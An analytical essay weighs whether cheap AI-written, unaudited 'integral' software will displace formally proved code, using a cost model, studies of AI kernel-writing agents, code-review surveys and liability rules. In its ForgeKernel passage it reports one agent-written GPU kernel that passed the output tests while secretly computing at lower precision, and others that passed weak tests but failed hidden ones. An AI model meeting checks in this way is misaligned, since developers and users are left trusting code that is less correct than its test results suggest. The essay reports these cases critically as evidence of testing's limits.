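Amazon relies more on the proof. According to AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS*, the company's assembly code for encrypting stored data was too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. Proofs can therefore reduce inspection, both by replacing reviews and by letting developers use code that reviewers couldn't check.

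People can still read the specification, which may be much shorter than the code. According to Lean's account of Cedar, the formal models are about a tenth of the size of the production code. For the Hyper-V packet formats, about 6,000 lines of specification produce 30,000 lines of C. But outsiders can audit a specification only if they have access to it and understand the language it's written in.

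People also still need to read the code wherever it has been changed after the proof. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* (2025) explains that developers edited some of the generated C by hand to suit particular platforms. They also edited generated assembly, but ran a translation validator on the result.

### Would cheaper proofs change demand?

When a company rejects a verified tool, we learn only that A + C + G was less than P at the time. If a proof would have taken many person-years, the sum could have been less than P even if A was large. Weak demand in the past is therefore poor evidence that companies would refuse assurance if AI agents made proofs much cheaper.

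The growth in demand would depend on how much of P consists of writing proofs. The missing proof was the main obstacle for Amazon's faster RSA code and Framatome's copying operations. AI agents have already added proved optimizations to CompCert, and researchers are using AI to generate verified parsers with EverParse.

Work besides the proofs would remain. Mozilla didn't have to write the HACL* proofs, but its engineers had to fix problems on BSD and Solaris and make their build system repeat the verification after every change. CompCert had a proof long before it received certification credit in aviation. Someone also has to write and review the specification.

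Adoption would also be less informative if proofs took little money or effort and didn't slow programs down, because even companies that place little value on assurance might accept them. The largest slowdown that companies accept would be a better measure of how much they value it. A library's maintainers could offer two versions of the same function, one proved and one faster but unproved, and record how often developers choose each. Varying the difference in speed would show how much performance developers are willing to give up for a proof.

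## Whether competition favours unaudited integral designs

Competing developers may face a similar choice between a proved program and a faster one. Suppose fusion recovers only part of the performance of integral design, and AI agents make integral designs cheap to produce. A developer could then ship an integral design without an audit, which here means reviewing the modular specification and proving that the program satisfies it. The faster program would cut computing bills, letting the developer charge less than rivals who still audit their programs. Those rivals would have to stop auditing or lose customers.

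### When skipping the audit pays

Whether this happens depends on four quantities:

- D is how much more the integral design saves than the fused one.
- K is the cost of the audit, including any delay it causes.
- L is the expected loss from errors that the audit would have prevented.
- s is the share of that loss that the developer itself bears.

A developer that follows its own interest skips the audit if

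D > sL − K

As an illustration, consider two developers with yearly computing bills of $1 million and $20,000. Suppose fusion would cut each bill by 30%, an integral design would cut it by 80%, and an audit costs $5,000 a year. If the bills are proportional to running time, the savings correspond to speedups of 1.43x and 5x, and the recovery share is about 22%.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
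|---|---|---|
| Yearly computing bill | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving from fusion | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Saving from an integral design | $800,000 | $16,000 |
| Extra saving, D | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the audit, K | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Skips the audit if its own expected loss is below | $505,000 | $15,000 |

Generating the integral design would also cost money, but the AI fees for each bespoke database engine described earlier were only about $300.

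Now suppose that errors in either unaudited program would cause expected damage of $600,000 a year. Either developer would pay for the audit if it bore all of this damage. The larger developer would skip the audit if it bore less than 84% of the damage, and the smaller one only if it bore less than 2.5%. If customers bore a third of the damage, the larger developer would gain $105,000 by skipping the audit, even though the total damage would exceed the total saving by $95,000.

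Competition adds pressure only if the saving is large enough to affect prices. For a company with total costs of $10 million, a saving of $500,000 is 5%, which could decide who wins a contract, while a saving of $10,000 is only 0.1%. The pressure is therefore likely to be strongest among companies that spend much of their budget on computing, such as cloud providers and AI developers.

### AI agents that write GPU kernels

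The argument also assumes that AI agents can produce competitive integral designs. Two systems published in November 2026 suggest that they can for GPU kernels.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) describes KernelSeek, a system in which a general-purpose coding agent speeds up an existing GPU kernel. A test program compares the outputs of each new version with those of the original and with a more precise calculation, then times every test case. If the agent tries to stop before meeting its target, the system makes it continue. When progress stalls, a person asks a short question, such as whether a supposed limit comes from the hardware or from the agent's own design.

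The agent wrote about 13,800 lines of attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia processors, without the libraries that experts normally use to arrange data and schedule work. On average, the kernels were 1.16 times as fast as the expert-written FlashAttention-3 on the older processor and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the newer one. Against the fastest available implementation for each test case, including Nvidia's own library, these averages fell to 1.10 and 1.07.

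Human guidance seems to have helped. On 26 test cases, an earlier agent with more tools but no human guidance reached only half of FlashAttention-3's speed, while KernelSeek was 13% faster than FlashAttention-3. This comparison rests on one run of each system, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related task.

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to plan how to split up the calculation and move the data, and another to write the code. The system can run and measure an existing GPU kernel but normally can't read its source code. When progress stalls, the planning agent can change the overall design. The finished kernel can then become the target for the next run.

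ForgeKernel matched or beat its target in 25 of 29 tests and was 10% faster on average. Most of that advantage came from seven comparisons with GPU kernels written by other AI systems, in which it was 39% faster. In the 22 comparisons with expert libraries, it was only 1.6% faster, even though Chen and colleagues reported the best run for each test.

A 1.6% speedup would save at most about $16,000 on a $1 million bill, so an AI-written replacement may add little to D where experts have already tuned an integral design. The saving can be larger for newer operations. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose agent given 24 hours and no existing code wrote a GPU kernel that was 83% faster than the expert library's version.

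Neither system proves its code correct, and both show the limits of testing. One of KernelSeek's GPU kernels passed all 40 tests. A person then asked whether the tests covered the ways applications use the operation. The agent switched to a fuller set, and the kernel passed only 52 of 58 tests. The agent fixed the errors, but one fast path in the finished code still depends on certain blocks of data being next to each other in memory.

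ForgeKernel's code for Huawei's Ascend processors passed all 1,060 standard test cases but failed 55 of 4,240 hidden ones. In another experiment, a modified version of ForgeKernel wrote a GPU kernel that was 16% faster than the expert one and passed the output tests, but it did its internal calculations at lower precision.

### Choosing the architecture of a computer network

A GPU kernel is only one part of a larger program, so success there doesn't show that AI can design whole integral systems. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the broader task of choosing the hardware and software for computer networks and cloud applications.

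They first asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the properties and requirements of 11 software systems. Of the 45 properties it listed, 20 were wrong, and it missed 22 that a human expert had included. For example, it ruled out using two common systems together because of an obscure conflict between particular versions. Its descriptions of five hardware systems were all correct.

Sahu and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to choose the supporting software for a hotel-booking application made of 18 services. Its choices largely followed the application's documentation, including an outdated option for running the services. It kept that option when the researchers changed the main goal from easy deployment to low latency.

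The study dates from April 2026 and is limited evidence about current AI agents. ChatGPT had one attempt at each design and could not test its work. Sahu and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with a method they had developed, which relied on facts supplied by experts. More recent agents have made good structural choices when they could measure the results. ForgeKernel's planning agent reorganized one attention kernel, and the new version was almost 10% faster.

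The difference may come from how easy it is to test a design. KernelSeek's agent ran 937 benchmarks, whereas testing a network design can require hardware that the company hasn't bought yet. AI agents are therefore likely to produce competitive integral designs first where testing is fast and cheap.

### How often developers check AI-written code

About half of developers say they consistently check AI-written code. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking tools, only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before adding it to a project, although 96% did not fully trust it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for an academic study, *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review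 could not keep up. People in both surveys may have overstated how careful they were.

In a larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Among those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. For 47%, this had become more common since the arrival of AI-assisted coding, and for 19% it had become less common. Developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up.

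Records of developers' activity also suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. By mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use and a slightly smaller share of the rest. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share fell below 30%.

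Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from their lowest to their highest use of AI, the number of changes merged without review rose by 31%, and incidents per change more than tripled. These are correlations, and Faros sells software for measuring such problems.

Developers don't always check more carefully when the stakes are higher. In an interview study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several participants described reviewing production code more strictly than internal or experimental code. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than other developers to approve most kinds of agent action, such as running commands, without close review.

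These studies probably cover mostly ordinary software, so they are better evidence about K than about D. Many developers already skip or shorten reviews to save time, even when this doesn't make the program faster.

### Software that nobody reads

Some companies have deliberately given up code review. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, forbids people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy 2026) explains that AI agents write and test the code, guided by specifications and scenarios. Simon Willison, a software developer who saw a demonstration of the team's work, confirmed that no human looks at the code (Willison 2026).

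For this approach, McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $250,000 over a working year. The smaller developer's extra saving of $10,000 would pay for ten days of that spending for one engineer. StrongDM's rules also don't require an integral design, since agents can write modular code that nobody reads.

People inside AI companies are reading less code too. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

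Failures are hard to trace to a missing review. An engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed one problem but would have introduced an error in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change. A reviewer might have read the code and missed the error, so the case doesn't show what a more careful review would have achieved. The rise in incidents that Faros reports is also ambiguous, because changes became larger and more complex as AI use increased.

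Companies have little reason to publicize such failures, so a shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that L is small. Experiments, such as the one in which the bespoke database engines returned wrong answers, are better evidence of the risk.

### Liability and rules on review

The share of losses that a developer bears, s, depends partly on the law. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that software factories like StrongDM's upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for them. If courts and contracts leave more of the damage with customers, s falls and skipping the audit becomes more attractive.

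The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will increase liability for some developers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. However, it mainly covers harm to individuals and their property and data. A business that lost money because of a wrong database query would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

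Customers can also require a review before they buy. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from the Linux distribution Debian and the software security organization OWASP require people to review every change. A company could write the same requirement into its contracts. But this rule doesn't guarantee a careful review. One engineer in the study said many people "just rubber stamp" changes.

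Bodkin and colleagues found gaps in other rules. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can understand what the systems can and can't do, but does not specify in detail how well. The 2026 revision of American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models excludes generative and agentic AI.

They propose that independent auditors question AI developers about a sample of their work. The developers would have to answer without help from AI. If they couldn't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. Sampling keeps the cost down. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues have not tried this, and they acknowledge that competition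 could lead AI companies to weaken the audits unless regulators require them.

### Why companies keep slower software

The condition for skipping the audit leaves out the work of switching to a new program. Companies have often passed up large savings because of that work. It was the main reason few developers adopted Google's Service Weaver, for example. AI agents make rewriting software less work, so companies may tolerate slow software less than they have in the past. A company that could save only 0.1% of its costs still has little reason to switch.

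An integral design also has to be updated as hardware and workloads change. According to Oliaro and colleagues, each new generation of Nvidia processors has required a new attention kernel, which takes experts months to write. KernelSeek's recorded work on two generations took about seven weeks.

Faster rewriting lets companies replace their programs often, but each unaudited replacement may contain new errors. If each replacement has a 1% chance of containing a serious error that the tests miss, a company that replaces its program every month has about an 11% chance of introducing at least one such error in a year.

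A general-purpose fallback can limit the damage. While the agent was working, KernelSeek used a slower GPU kernel for any case that its fast code did not yet support. The bespoke database engines likewise pass unfamiliar queries to an ordinary database. A fallback helps only if the program detects that a case is outside its limits.

A slow fallback can cancel out the time an integral design saves. Suppose an integral program is five times as fast as the original on 99% of the work, but the remaining 1% goes to a fallback that is 100 times slower than the original. The whole job then takes about 20% longer than before. KernelSeek had a similar problem early on, when several attention settings ran on the fallback at about a hundredth of FlashAttention-3's speed.

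### Would cheap proofs remove the dilemma?

An AI agent could design an integral program and then prove that it satisfies the modular specification, so the audited choice would no longer be limited to what fusion can achieve. Suppose the best integral design that agents can prove correct saves 75% of the computing bill. Skipping the audit would then save the larger developer an extra $50,000 instead of $500,000, and the smaller developer $1,000 instead of $10,000. If an audit still costs $5,000, the larger developer would skip it only if its own expected loss is below $55,000, and the smaller developer only if its own expected loss is below $6,000.

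Database experiments suggest that this is realistic for some tasks. In the JetStream study, the average speedup was 89 times for the verified programs and 584 times for the tested ones. If a $1 million bill fell in proportion, it would be about $11,200 with the verified programs and $1,700 with the tested ones. Skipping the proof would save only about another $9,500, before counting the cost of keeping the precomputed data up to date.

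Proof tools can't yet handle some of the fastest programs. For example, KernelSeek's code for Nvidia's Hopper processors uses asynchronous copying and 8-bit numbers, which LARK does not yet support. Unaudited designs may keep their advantage for such programs until the tools improve.

Even with cheaper proofs, someone still has to write and review the specification. If that work accounts for most of the $5,000 audit, it now matters more to the smaller developer than the extra $1,000 in computing costs. Handing it to AI is risky because a proof based on a wrong requirement would certify a program that does the wrong thing, and Sahu and colleagues found errors in Gemini's software descriptions.

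Proofs make some assumptions easier to notice. If a GPU kernel is correct only when certain blocks of data are next to each other in memory, the agent has to either prove that they always are or add this condition to the specification. A reviewer can then ask whether the condition is reasonable. But if everyone has overlooked a requirement, the proof won't reveal it.

Reviewers have already begun to concentrate on questions of this kind. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. But if developers stop reading code, they may lose knowledge they need to write good specifications. One engineer described code review as the main way to understand what was happening in the product. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming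 library understood it less well.
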